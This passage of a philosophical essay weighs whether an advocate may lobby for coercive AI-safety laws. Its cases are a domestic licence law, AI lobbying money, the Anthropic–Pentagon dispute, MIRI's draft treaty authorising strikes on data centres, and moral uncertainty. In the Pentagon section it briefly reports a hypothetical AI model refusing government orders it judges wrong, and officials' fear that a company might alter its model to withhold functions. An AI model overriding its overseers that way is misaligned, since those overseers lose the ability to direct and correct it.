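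Sledge also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it goes to elections. That includes $20 million it announced in February, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Companies also lobby officials directly, which costs less. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, so only part of the money went on AI safety rules.

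Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It argues that spending on this scale affects who can run for office and what they do once elected. Election results only weakly support the idea that AI money can buy wins. Public First outspent its opponent by almost two to one in the Bores race and still lost, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

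However, money can distort legislators' decisions even when it doesn't win a race. Seeing $8.1 million go toward defeating the author of an AI law might make other legislators slower to write one, and seeing $15 million go toward supporting him might make them quicker, regardless of whether the law is just.

Supporters of AI safeguards can say they are only trying to match the industry's spending, and that legislators would otherwise hear just one side. This is a decent reason to pay for advertisements that make an argument openly. Voters should still be as suspicious of Anthropic's money as of OpenAI's, because both companies would have to follow the rules and compete under them. Hidden money is harder to excuse, because voters can't allow for a donor's self-interest if they don't know who the donor is. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through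 newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Private access causes a similar problem. If Ruth drafts the prison clause over dinner with a committee chair, Northgate can't answer arguments it never hears. She could largely fix this by publishing her briefing papers.

Exaggeration may be more tempting than secrecy. Informed estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary enormously, so a lobbyist who tells a committee that "scientists put it at 10%" can cite a real survey and still mislead the committee. Estlund excuses a mistaken decision only if it was reasonable on the appropriate evidence, and Ruth supplied some of the evidence.

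### A law from an illegitimate state

Suppose a group of generals seizes power and issues the same licence law, word for word. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but issuing one just law doesn't make a junta a just institution. This case matters for AI policy because MIRI's draft agreement depends on the Chinese government enforcing AI limits at home, and some people doubt that an unelected government has the right to rule.

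On Simmons's view, an illegitimate state may still do what anyone else may do. If Dana's training run actually endangers millions of people, soldiers who impound her chips don't wrong her, so Ruth isn't complicit in a wrong. But if the run was harmless or the sentence was too long, neither the guard nor Ruth can say that a proper authority settled the matter, even if the mistake was honest. Ruth's proposal therefore has to be right under the junta, while under a democracy it may be enough that it was reasonable.

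Renzo gives another reason for caution. He thinks people normally have a duty not to support a seriously unjust state, and that obeying it is a form of support. The state's good and bad activities are hard to separate, since the taxes that pay for a just war may also pay for persecution. He compares such a state to a mob family that feeds the poor but still has no right to anyone's obedience, even about food. Thomas Christiano suggests instead that an unjust state might be legitimate in some areas but not others.

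AI enforcement is poorly suited to that sort of separation, because inspectors who can find hidden chips can also find a dissident's servers. Ruth's position would be easier to defend if she asked the generals to stop their own dangerous training runs, which they could do without any new power over anyone else.

### When someone else holds the power

Even a legitimate government may pass its licensing agency on to a successor that is illegitimate or merely vindictive. The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this warning in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026). He thinks terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could redefine them. If an AI model refused a government order it judged to be wrong, officials could call that an autonomy risk and ban the model.

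Others had made similar arguments. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a polemic against a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, warned that passionate bureaucrats would go beyond the letter of the law.

Patel was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The company had a $200 million contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic said officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force the company to remove its safeguards.

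Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The analyst Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that the ban would decimate Anthropic, which rents its computing power from military contractors such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He thinks the announcement went further than the law allows, but he also thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, rather than an unelected executive.

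The courts split on whether the designations were lawful. In August, a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which had a different legal basis. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). His reasoning is uncomfortably close to Patel's example, although the ruling concerns only the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

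None of this required an AI safety law, so defeating the licence law wouldn't have protected Anthropic, which is some comfort to Ruth. But the licence law would give a vindictive government a stronger weapon, because a company that loses its licence can't train its next large model. A company that the Pentagon calls a supply-chain risk can still sell to hospitals and banks.

The dispute was awkward for people who had spent years calling for government oversight of AI. Rob Wiblin counts himself among them in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). The charge that they are hypocrites is weak, because someone can want inspectors to check AI models for danger and still object when officials punish a company over contract terms. It is harder to answer the charge that they are naive, because the inspectors might work for those same officials.

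### What Ruth owes the people under the law

Under William Lloyd Garrison's rule, Ruth isn't responsible when officials exceed their lawful powers unless she had good reason to expect it. After the events of 2026, she has good reason to expect that some will try.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new government has a 5% chance of abusing the licensing power. Over ten governments, the chance that at least one abuses it is about 40%. If the law expires after two governments, the chance is about 10%, unless later legislators renew it. So Ruth shouldn't judge the law only by the people who will enforce it first.

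Ruth should also look for words that a hostile official could exploit. In the licence law, the most dangerous word is "adequate", because an official could find any critic's safety measures inadequate. She could ask for published tests, a deadline for each decision, and a judge who can order the agency to grant a licence. She could also ask for a clause that forbids the agency to consider a company's politics or its refusal to work for the government.

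Careful wording in the law seems to have helped Anthropic somewhat. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the company pointed out that one of the statutes requires the Pentagon to use the least restrictive means of protecting its supply chain. It said the formal letter it received therefore covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, much less than Hegseth had announced. But the wording didn't stop officials from trying, and a smaller company might not have survived the months of uncertainty.

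Ruth should hesitate to ask for some powers at all. A tyrant could do little with a rule about counting operations, but a great deal with a list of everyone who can do advanced AI research and permission to read their messages. She should want much better evidence that this surveillance is necessary than she would for the counting rule, even if she trusts everyone who would hold the power now.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander argues that the supply-chain law should probably be repealed just because an official considered using it this way, however useful it is against companies like Huawei. That standard is probably too strict for a law that guards against a real risk of mass death, because someone will eventually consider abusing almost any power. But Ruth could say before the vote what kind of abuse would make her campaign for repeal. If the bill's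 sponsors strip out the safeguards, she may have to oppose a bill she helped write.

Ruth's duties continue after the law passes. If the agency refuses Northgate a licence because Dana criticised the president, Ruth should defend Northgate in public. She has more reason to do so than a stranger, because she helped give the agency its power. Legislators may also be more willing to believe her, since nobody could accuse her of being Northgate's friend.

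## May a treaty be enforced against countries that never joined it?

Suppose Ruth now lobbies for a treaty like MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban large training runs everywhere. Marenia, a peaceful democracy of ten million people, refuses to sign. Its parliament has debated the danger from AI and judged it to be small, and a company there has started a run far above the treaty's limit. May the treaty's members bomb the data centre?

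Most of the arguments that might justify a state in imprisoning Dana don't justify enforcing the treaty against Marenia. Locke's argument requires consent, which Marenia refused. Christiano thinks people should accept a decision in which they had an equal say, but no Marenian could vote for the legislators who ratified the treaty. His theory seems to support the authority of Marenia's own parliament instead.

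On the other hand, the members' citizens had no vote in Marenia's decision to allow the run, although it might kill them. Without a common vote, the members have no right to govern Marenia, but they may still have a right to defend themselves. Their position is then roughly the one Huemer assigns to every state, which may do only what anyone may do to stop a real threat. They would have to justify a strike by the danger of the run, because the treaty's limit does not oblige Marenia to stop a harmless run.

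### The airstrike proposal and Article XII

Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", meaning one in a country outside the agreement. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, but he explained on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The LessWrong post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* collects his replies. He accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He didn't expect governments to adopt the policy.

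*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* uses North Korea, which it says has about 50 nuclear bombs, as an example of enforcement against a country outside the treaty. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the paper argues, the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. The paper says North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear attack. It argues that governments should make such threats very plainly because wars often start when one side misreads a warning, as Hitler may have misread Britain's promise to defend Poland.

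The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, has a draft treaty. Article I would require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing superintelligence. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A note to the article compares a non-signatory's creation of even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

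Article XII of the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions". It claims a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act pre-emptively. A member could act if it had "credible evidence" that any state or other actor was working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intended to. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.

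The article also sets limits that many real wars have lacked. Members couldn't use a strike as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. But the attacker would have to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

The later agreement by Scher and colleagues keeps almost all of this wording but changes who oversees the use of force. In the book's draft, an Executive Council would review each action and report to a conference of all the members, and an international agency would certify that the dangerous activity had stopped. The later text drops the report to the conference and has the coalition certify this instead. According to MIRI, the Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would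 act only by unanimous consent. Either country could presumably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

Both drafts permit attacks but do not require them. A single member can decide that the evidence is good enough, with review afterwards. The danger also does not have to be close, because "imminently" describes when a country plans to begin its AI work. A member could therefore strike years before the work could hurt anyone.

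### What the law says about force

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member state without that state's consent. Article XII of the agreement refers to non-members violating it, but Marenia can't violate an agreement it never joined. The members could promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind Marenia, which would keep its right of self-defence against an unlawful attack.

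The members also couldn't permit one another to break the UN Charter, because the Charter takes priority over other treaties. Article 2(4) forbids states to use force against each other or to threaten it. So if bombing Marenia's data centre would be illegal, threatening to bomb it would be illegal too, however clearly the members worded the threat.

They also could not bomb Marenia to make it sign. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), voids a treaty obtained by unlawful force or threats. Article 53 voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may opt out. Most international lawyers think the ban on aggression is such a norm, so a carelessly drafted clause authorizing military strikes could void the whole treaty.

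The Charter does allow force if the Security Council authorises it. This would largely solve the problem of consent, since Marenia agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN. In 2004 the Council required every country, including those outside the nuclear treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. It could perhaps ban dangerous training runs the same way. But the United States and China couldn't pass a resolution by themselves, because Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council among the earlier steps, but it doesn't require members to accept a refusal.

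The Charter also allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this must explain to the Council how its action qualifies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the burden falls on the state using force. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait to be attacked. In a dispute over an 1837 British raid on the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied Canadian rebels, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

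Middle East Eye summarises three views, distinguished by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, of when a state may use force in self-defence. The strictest view allows it only after an attack. The anticipatory view also allows it against an imminent attack. Some people take "imminent" to mean "about to happen", while others think an attack is imminent if an enemy has the intent and capability to attack and this is the last chance to stop it. The preventive view would allow force against even more distant threats, and Milanovic thinks the UN Charter rules it out.

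The idea of a last chance seems to fit AI quite well, because stopping a training run is much easier than stopping a superintelligence. But Marenia doesn't intend to attack anyone. Its company might build something that kills people by accident, and calling that an armed attack by Marenia is a stretch. So without the Council's approval, bombing the data centre would almost certainly be illegal.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he defends AI treaties by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force. He can still say that Marenia could predict the strike and avoid it. But the targets of Safeguard, the private group that enforced its own limit on training runs after fair warning, could do the same. A coalition of states acting without the Council is in much the same position as Safeguard. A coalition that represented most of humanity would have a better claim to act than a private company,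 but two governments and a few allies wouldn't represent most of humanity.

### Osirak, Iran and North Korea

Yudkowsky's precedent for striking a non-signatory is Israel's attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be off work. It claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a clear violation of the UN Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record.

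The resolution also noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. Osirak is therefore a poor precedent for attacking a non-member, because in that case a non-member attacked a member. The Council worried that the raid threatened the whole inspection system. A country has less reason to let inspectors in if its enemies may bomb the site anyway.

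It's also unclear whether the raid worked. Yudkowsky argues that without the raid, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme larger and more determined than the one before it.

Iran was also an NPT member when Israel attacked it on June 13, 2025, and when the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites nine days later. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, writes that international inspectors had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel's attack. But according to American intelligence reports from earlier that year, Iran was at least a year away from having a warhead for a ballistic missile and had made no final decision to build one. By one estimate, more than 1,000 people died in Iran, including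 over 400 civilians. Israel said it had killed 11 nuclear scientists.

The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Galbraith reports that only Israel clearly supported the bombing at the Council, while China, Russia and several other countries doubted or denied that it was legal. A petition by international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog called the American and Israeli attacks illegal. China's reaction matters because, under MIRI's draft, China would have to help lead a coalition that claims a similar right. So far, talks between the United States and China on AI have produced nothing close to such a clause.

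The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during nuclear negotiations in which Omani mediators had described a deal as "within reach", according to Jadaliyya. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) sets out the American legal case, which treats the attack as the latest round of a continuing conflict. Milanovic thought the attack seemed unlawful even on the anticipatory view, because nobody had shown that Iran intended an immediate attack. The claim that Israel had one last window of opportunity seems to ignore the ceasefire of June 2025, according to an analysis in Just Security. A treaty may allow force only as a last resort, but the state that wants to use force often decides when the other options have run out.

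The 2025 bombing also left inspectors knowing less. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) explains that by mid-September they still couldn't verify what had happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Model weights would be even easier to lose track of, because they fit on a few drives and anyone who has them can copy them.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and all built nuclear weapons, and no coalition bombed their reactors to stop them. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions. The UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but nobody attacked North Korea for leaving.

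Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty, though they admit the sanctions failed to stop the programme. Under their draft treaty, a country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then worked on superintelligence. A former member agreed to those terms when it joined, so the members have a better claim against it than against Marenia, which never did.

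### Do treaties need airstrikes?

One critic of the *TIME* essay objected that governments enforce most treaties without military force, by isolating violators diplomatically, withholding aid, imposing sanctions, freezing assets and threatening to stop complying themselves. According to Finke, the existing literature on AI agreements describes two arrangements. In one, governments respond to violations much as they do under other treaties, perhaps with sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. In the other, members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them.

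The objection is right about treaties in general. Even if all domestic law rests on the threat of prison, it doesn't follow that every treaty rests on the threat of war. An advocate can ask for an AI treaty without asking for airstrikes, just as people campaigned for limits on ozone-destroying chemicals without calling for military force.

MIRI can reply that retaliating in kind, one of the usual ways to enforce an agreement, doesn't work here. When a country breaks a trade agreement, others may raise their own tariffs. But if Marenia builds superintelligence and the members respond by building it too, they make the danger worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. So a treaty that did nothing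 about non-members would gain only a little time.

They also think the draft should mention force, which similar agreements leave unsaid, because a clear threat deters better and a written clause can limit when and how members attack. That is a fair point, and stating the threat is more honest than leaving it implicit. But a written clause may also make hesitant states more willing to strike, because they can point to a text that appears to permit it.

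### Kant and the missing judge

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant denied that states could force other states to accept a common authority, because each already has a lawful constitution of its own. He thought individuals could force one another to do so when they had no common judge, like Dana and her neighbours before there was a licence law. States that disagree about the danger from AI have no common judge either, but Kant wanted states to form a voluntary federation, partly because he feared that a world government would become a despotism. On this view, the treaty's members may invite Marenia to accept their inspectors but may not compel it to.

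The treaty's members might still have a right to defend themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant allowed that without a common judge, a state could strike first against another's preparations for war, or even against a menacing growth in its power. He was more sceptical in *Perpetual Peace*, where he argued that if a state openly announced that it would attack any neighbour that grew too strong, it would defeat its own purpose, because the stronger neighbour would act first.

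Yudkowsky expects the opposite, since he wants the threat to be public so that nobody has to carry it out. Who is right probably depends on whether the project can be hidden. A public threat gives Marenia a good reason not to start if it needs tens of thousands of chips in one building, but a reason to hide and hurry if it can spread the work over small secret sites.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a partial substitute for Kant's missing judge in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They think preventive force can sometimes be justified to protect people's basic rights, but only under institutions that hold the attackers to account. A government would first have to present its evidence to other states. After the attack, an impartial body would investigate, and the government would face penalties if its claims were false. This is meant to make governments more careful about the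 claims they use to justify a war.

This would be hard to apply fully to AI. Investigators in Marenia could check logs and power records to see whether the company had been doing a huge training run. They probably couldn't find out whether the finished model would have killed anyone, because the strike kept it from being finished. A government that exaggerated the danger might never be caught. Still, a review by people from outside the coalition would be much better than Article XII's review, in which the attacker might have a veto.

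In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane ask what gives an international institution the right to rule when there is no world democracy. They judge it by whether it has the continuing consent of democratic states, respects basic human rights, and achieves better results than feasible alternatives. It should also follow its own rules and give outsiders enough information to criticise it.

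MIRI's technical body might do fairly well on results if the danger is real and nothing milder would work. The Executive Council does badly on consent, because other democracies could join the treaty without getting a seat, and on openness, because much of the evidence for a strike would come from American and Chinese spies. These faults matter a great deal when the Council reviews the bombing of a country that hasn't joined, and less when it sets testing standards for countries that have.

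### The people in the building

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argues against a general right to attack distant threats. If every state had this right, rivals in any arms race could each claim it against the other, and wars would become much more common. He allows an exception for what he calls rogue states, meaning militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of aggression, and a growing capacity to do harm. He thinks such a state can be likely enough to attack that its potential victims needn't wait until the last moment to strike first.

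Marenia has none of these traits, except perhaps the capacity. Yudkowsky could say that this doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would kill people whether or not its makers were violent. But Luban's worry about a general rule applies strongly to AI. Article XII allows action against members as well as non-members, so China could invoke it against an American laboratory, or the United States against a Chinese one. Each has reasons unrelated to extinction to want the other's AI industry damaged.

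Jeff McMahan raises a different problem in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). In an ordinary defensive war, the attacking soldiers have done something that makes them liable to force. A preventive war starts before the aggression does, so it may kill soldiers who have done nothing wrong and would never have agreed to attack anyone. McMahan doesn't conclude that preventive war is always wrong, because some of those who die may already share responsibility for the threat, and a great enough danger may justify harming some who don't.

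Suppose 60 people are working the night shift in Marenia's data centre. Twelve of them run the training, and the rest are guards, electricians, cleaners and technicians who look after a hospital's records in the next hall. The twelve are at most minimally responsible for the threat, since they sincerely believe the model is safe, and the cleaners threaten nobody. A missile that destroys the chips kills 20 people, most of whom had no part in the training.

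Even many absolutists could accept a missile strike to stop a training run. The absolute rule that McNaughton and Rawling describe forbids intentionally killing innocent people, and the treaty members intend only to destroy the chips. They would be just as pleased if nobody were there when the missile hit. If the run really was about to kill eight billion people and only a missile could stop it, most deontologists would probably allow the strike.

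But they would want a warning first. Two days' notice would allow time to evacuate the staff and move the hospital's patient records. The company could also copy the model's weights in that time, but it couldn't move tens of thousands of chips, and it would struggle to finish the training run without them. A strike without warning therefore needs a special reason, such as a model so close to completion that its weights are already dangerous, but Article XII doesn't require one.

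Killing the scientists would be much harder to defend, because their deaths would be intended. The attackers in 2025 targeted some of Iran's scientists, and someone might argue for doing the same to the few hundred people who can build the most advanced models. But the Marenian engineers pose a less immediate threat than an attacking soldier, since they could still quit and take other jobs. Article XII's list of permitted actions covers hardware, facilities and other assets but doesn't mention people, and advocates should want it to expressly rule out killing researchers.

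The strike's worst consequence could be a later war. Suppose Marenia has nuclear weapons, and the strike carries a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, which amounts to five million expected deaths. If the run has a 1% chance of killing everyone and the strike halves it, the strike saves about 40 million expected lives. But if that chance is only 0.1%, halving it saves four million, so the expected deaths from war exceed the expected lives saved, even without counting the 20 people in the building.

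These figures are guesses, and the case for striking a country without nuclear weapons would be much stronger. But most of the people who would die in the war neither develop AI nor vote in any country that took part in the decision. A deontologist who accepts some risk to the night shift may reasonably refuse to impose the risk of war on these people.

### Chips and sanctions

MIRI thinks members could do most of the enforcement without physically interfering with the data centre. In a LessWrong post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI points out that almost all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. A coalition that included these companies' home countries and China could stop selling chips to Marenia, whose existing chips would gradually wear out.

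Refusing to sell is morally quite different from bombing. Nobody in Marenia has a right to buy chips from Nvidia, any more than I have a right to buy your car. The refusal still involves some force, because members would have to punish their own smugglers, but those smugglers live under laws their own governments made. The book's draft goes further by denying non-members the right to own or operate certain chips. If Marenia has already bought the chips, they belong to Marenians, and seizing them at sea or in a warehouse would be using force against another country.

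Denying chips could still harm people who threaten nobody, such as Marenian patients whose hospitals need AI. MIRI suggests giving member countries access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. It would be better to offer Marenian hospitals some supervised access too, since their patients didn't decide to stay out of the treaty. That would weaken the incentive to join, but the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and a hospital using an approved model under supervision doesn't bring superintelligence closer.

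Sanctions are harder to judge. They can be as harsh as an airstrike, and Yudkowsky himself says that they can starve families. The broad UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished millions of people who had no say in what Saddam Hussein did.

Some deontologists should find broad trade sanctions worse than a strike on the data centre in one respect. If the members block most of Marenia's trade so that hungry citizens will put pressure on their government, they are using those citizens' suffering as a means, whereas the deaths in a strike would be a side effect. Sanctions that freeze the AI company's assets or keep its executives from travelling avoid this problem because they fall on people who are contributing to the danger. The members should try these, along with chip controls, long before they consider cutting off a whole country's trade.

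Cyberattacks can also do less harm than missiles. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, malware reportedly from the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. An attack that quietly corrupted Marenia's training run would kill nobody if it worked as planned. It would still violate Marenia's rights unless the run was dangerous, and if it spread to the hospital's servers, it could kill patients.

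### What Ruth would answer for

If Ruth lobbies for Article XII, she asks the treaty's members to threaten to bomb people under certain conditions. As with the prison clause in the licence law, she shares responsibility if they carry out the threat, even if she hoped they would never need to.

She also loses her best defence, which was that her opponents had a fair hearing. When she lobbied for the licence law, Dana and Northgate could answer her in front of legislators who were supposed to represent everyone the law would bind. Nobody in her own legislature represents the Marenians, and a senator who ignored them would probably lose no votes. If the strike turns out to be a mistake, she can't tell the cleaners' families that they had a fair hearing. Her proposal, like Ruth's to the generals, therefore has to be right, whereas it was perhaps enough for the licence law to be reasonable.

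Ruth could make the clause easier to defend by asking for better terms. It could require the members to go to the Security Council first, give Marenia a chance to show inspectors that its run is safe, and warn the staff before a strike. It could also assign the review to judges from countries outside the coalition and require compensation for bystanders whatever the judges found. Some of these changes would take time, and there might be very little in a real emergency, but Ruth should ask for every change that doesn't make the treaty useless.

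Even if Ruth gets those terms, governments might ignore them. The 2026 attack on Iran during negotiations gives her good reason to expect that some government will call a strike a last resort when it isn't. She therefore can't disown such a strike by saying she never asked for it. And if she helps to establish that a country may bomb another over a disputed forecast about AI, she shouldn't be surprised when a country she distrusts uses the same argument to justify bombing a data centre in hers.

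Ruth could instead campaign for a treaty that relies on chip controls and targeted sanctions, and that leaves any use of force against non-members to the Security Council. She would then be asking for much less force against people who had no vote. But if she privately expects the members to bomb Marenia anyway, and supports the treaty partly for that reason, she would be asking for the same threat without admitting it, and leaving out Article XII wouldn't excuse her.

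## How should an advocate act who is unsure whether such coercion is permitted?

Suppose Ruth thinks the case against lobbying for coercive laws probably fails, but gives a 10% chance to a strict view that forbids anyone to ask the state to use force. She has to decide this year whether to campaign for the licence law, before she has settled the philosophical question.

Some philosophers would tell Ruth to ignore the 10%. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people should do what morality requires, however unsure of it they are. She reasons that if our moral beliefs changed what we ought to do, someone who held a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, yet a slaveholder who sincerely approved of slavery was still to blame. Harman may be right about blame, but her answer doesn't help Ruth choose, just as telling a doctor to prescribe whatever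 turns out to be safe doesn't help if the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

### What a 10% doubt is worth

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, use a method in which you score each option under each moral theory, multiply each score by your confidence in that theory, and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total, which may not be the one favored by the theory you think most likely. Under this method, someone who is 60% sure that only consequences matter, but 40% sure of a theory on which killing is very wrong, shouldn't kill for slightly better consequences.

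The numbers in Ruth's case are illustrative. Compared with staying out, lobbying for the licence law scores +10 on her ordinary view, and −50 if the strict view is true and forbids it. A lesser law with the same penalties would do less good, so lobbying for it scores only +4 on her ordinary view.

The advice depends on the version of the strict view. It may be absolute, or it may permit coercion once the danger passes some threshold. In the table, the danger from AI is assumed to fall short of that threshold. The view may forbid asking for any enforceable law, or only for laws that go beyond protecting people's rights. Ruth gives each of the two laws an even chance of going beyond that, which halves the chance that the narrower version forbids asking for it.

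| Strict view | Chance that it forbids the law | Licence law | Lesser law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, all enforceable laws | 10% | −∞: stay out | −∞: stay out |
| Absolute, only laws beyond protecting rights | 5% | −∞: stay out | −∞: stay out |
| Threshold, all enforceable laws | 10% | +4: lobby | −1.4: stay out |
| Threshold, only laws beyond protecting rights | 5% | +7: lobby | +1.3: lobby |

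The licence law's score in the third row, for example, is 90% of 10 minus 10% of 50. If the danger reached the threshold, the strict view would no longer count against the law.

The absolute views score minus infinity because no amount of good can outweigh an absolute ban, and 10% of minus infinity, or even a millionth of it, is still minus infinity. On the first view, Ruth couldn't even lobby for a law against murder. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this "Pascalian paralysis". It gets worse if Ruth also gives a tiny chance to an absolute duty to protect her neighbours, because then staying out might be infinitely wrong too, and the calculation has no answer.

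Tarsney's own rule avoids the infinite sums. It rules out an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value and more likely to reach some. He imagines that he has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. In the simplest case, he must skip the game only if the chance that he promised is at least 50%. By that standard, a 10% doubt wouldn't stop Ruth from lobbying.

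The limit drops when the benefits are uncertain. It falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil the afternoon. Ruth's benefits are much less certain, since she may have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting the law passed. At those odds, the limit is about 0.1%, and her 10% doubt would require her to stay out.

But this depends on the assumption in Tarsney's example that keeping an absolute duty is infinitely good, just as breaking one is infinitely bad. It is hard to believe that not lobbying is infinitely good, since most people don't lobby on any given day. If not lobbying has zero value instead, the rule again permits Ruth to lobby. Tarsney worries more that his rule is too lenient, because it would permit a judge to sentence a defendant who was 49% likely to be innocent. He offers it as a minimum requirement and allows for stricter ones.

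### Is 10% too high?

To accept the four-step argument against advocates, Ruth has to accept several claims at once. Suppose she gives each of them these odds, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- Coercion breaks a constraint that the danger from AI doesn't override: 40%.
- The licence law is coercion of that kind: 50%.
- Officials have no more right to use such force than anyone else: 30%.
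- Asking for the force is about as wrong as using it: 40%.

Multiplied together, these come to 2.4%. To reach 10%, she would have to give the four claims about 56% each.

Ruth should be careful with this result, because any conclusion can look unlikely if you divide the argument for it into enough steps. The claims also tend to be correlated. If Huemer is right about the first, he is more likely to be right about the third, and raising the third to 80% brings the total to 6.4%. Other arguments also lead to the same conclusion. William Lloyd Garrison's pacifists derived most of it from the Bible, so Ruth might add another percentage point.

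Suppose she settles on 3.4%. Lobbying for the licence law then scores about +2 even if the strict view covers all enforceable laws, so she may go ahead. But small doubts still matter for the harshest measures. If wrongly asking for a missile strike scores −5,000, a 3.4% chance that the request is wrong lowers its expected score by 170 points, far more than the licence law was worth.

### What if everyone did it?

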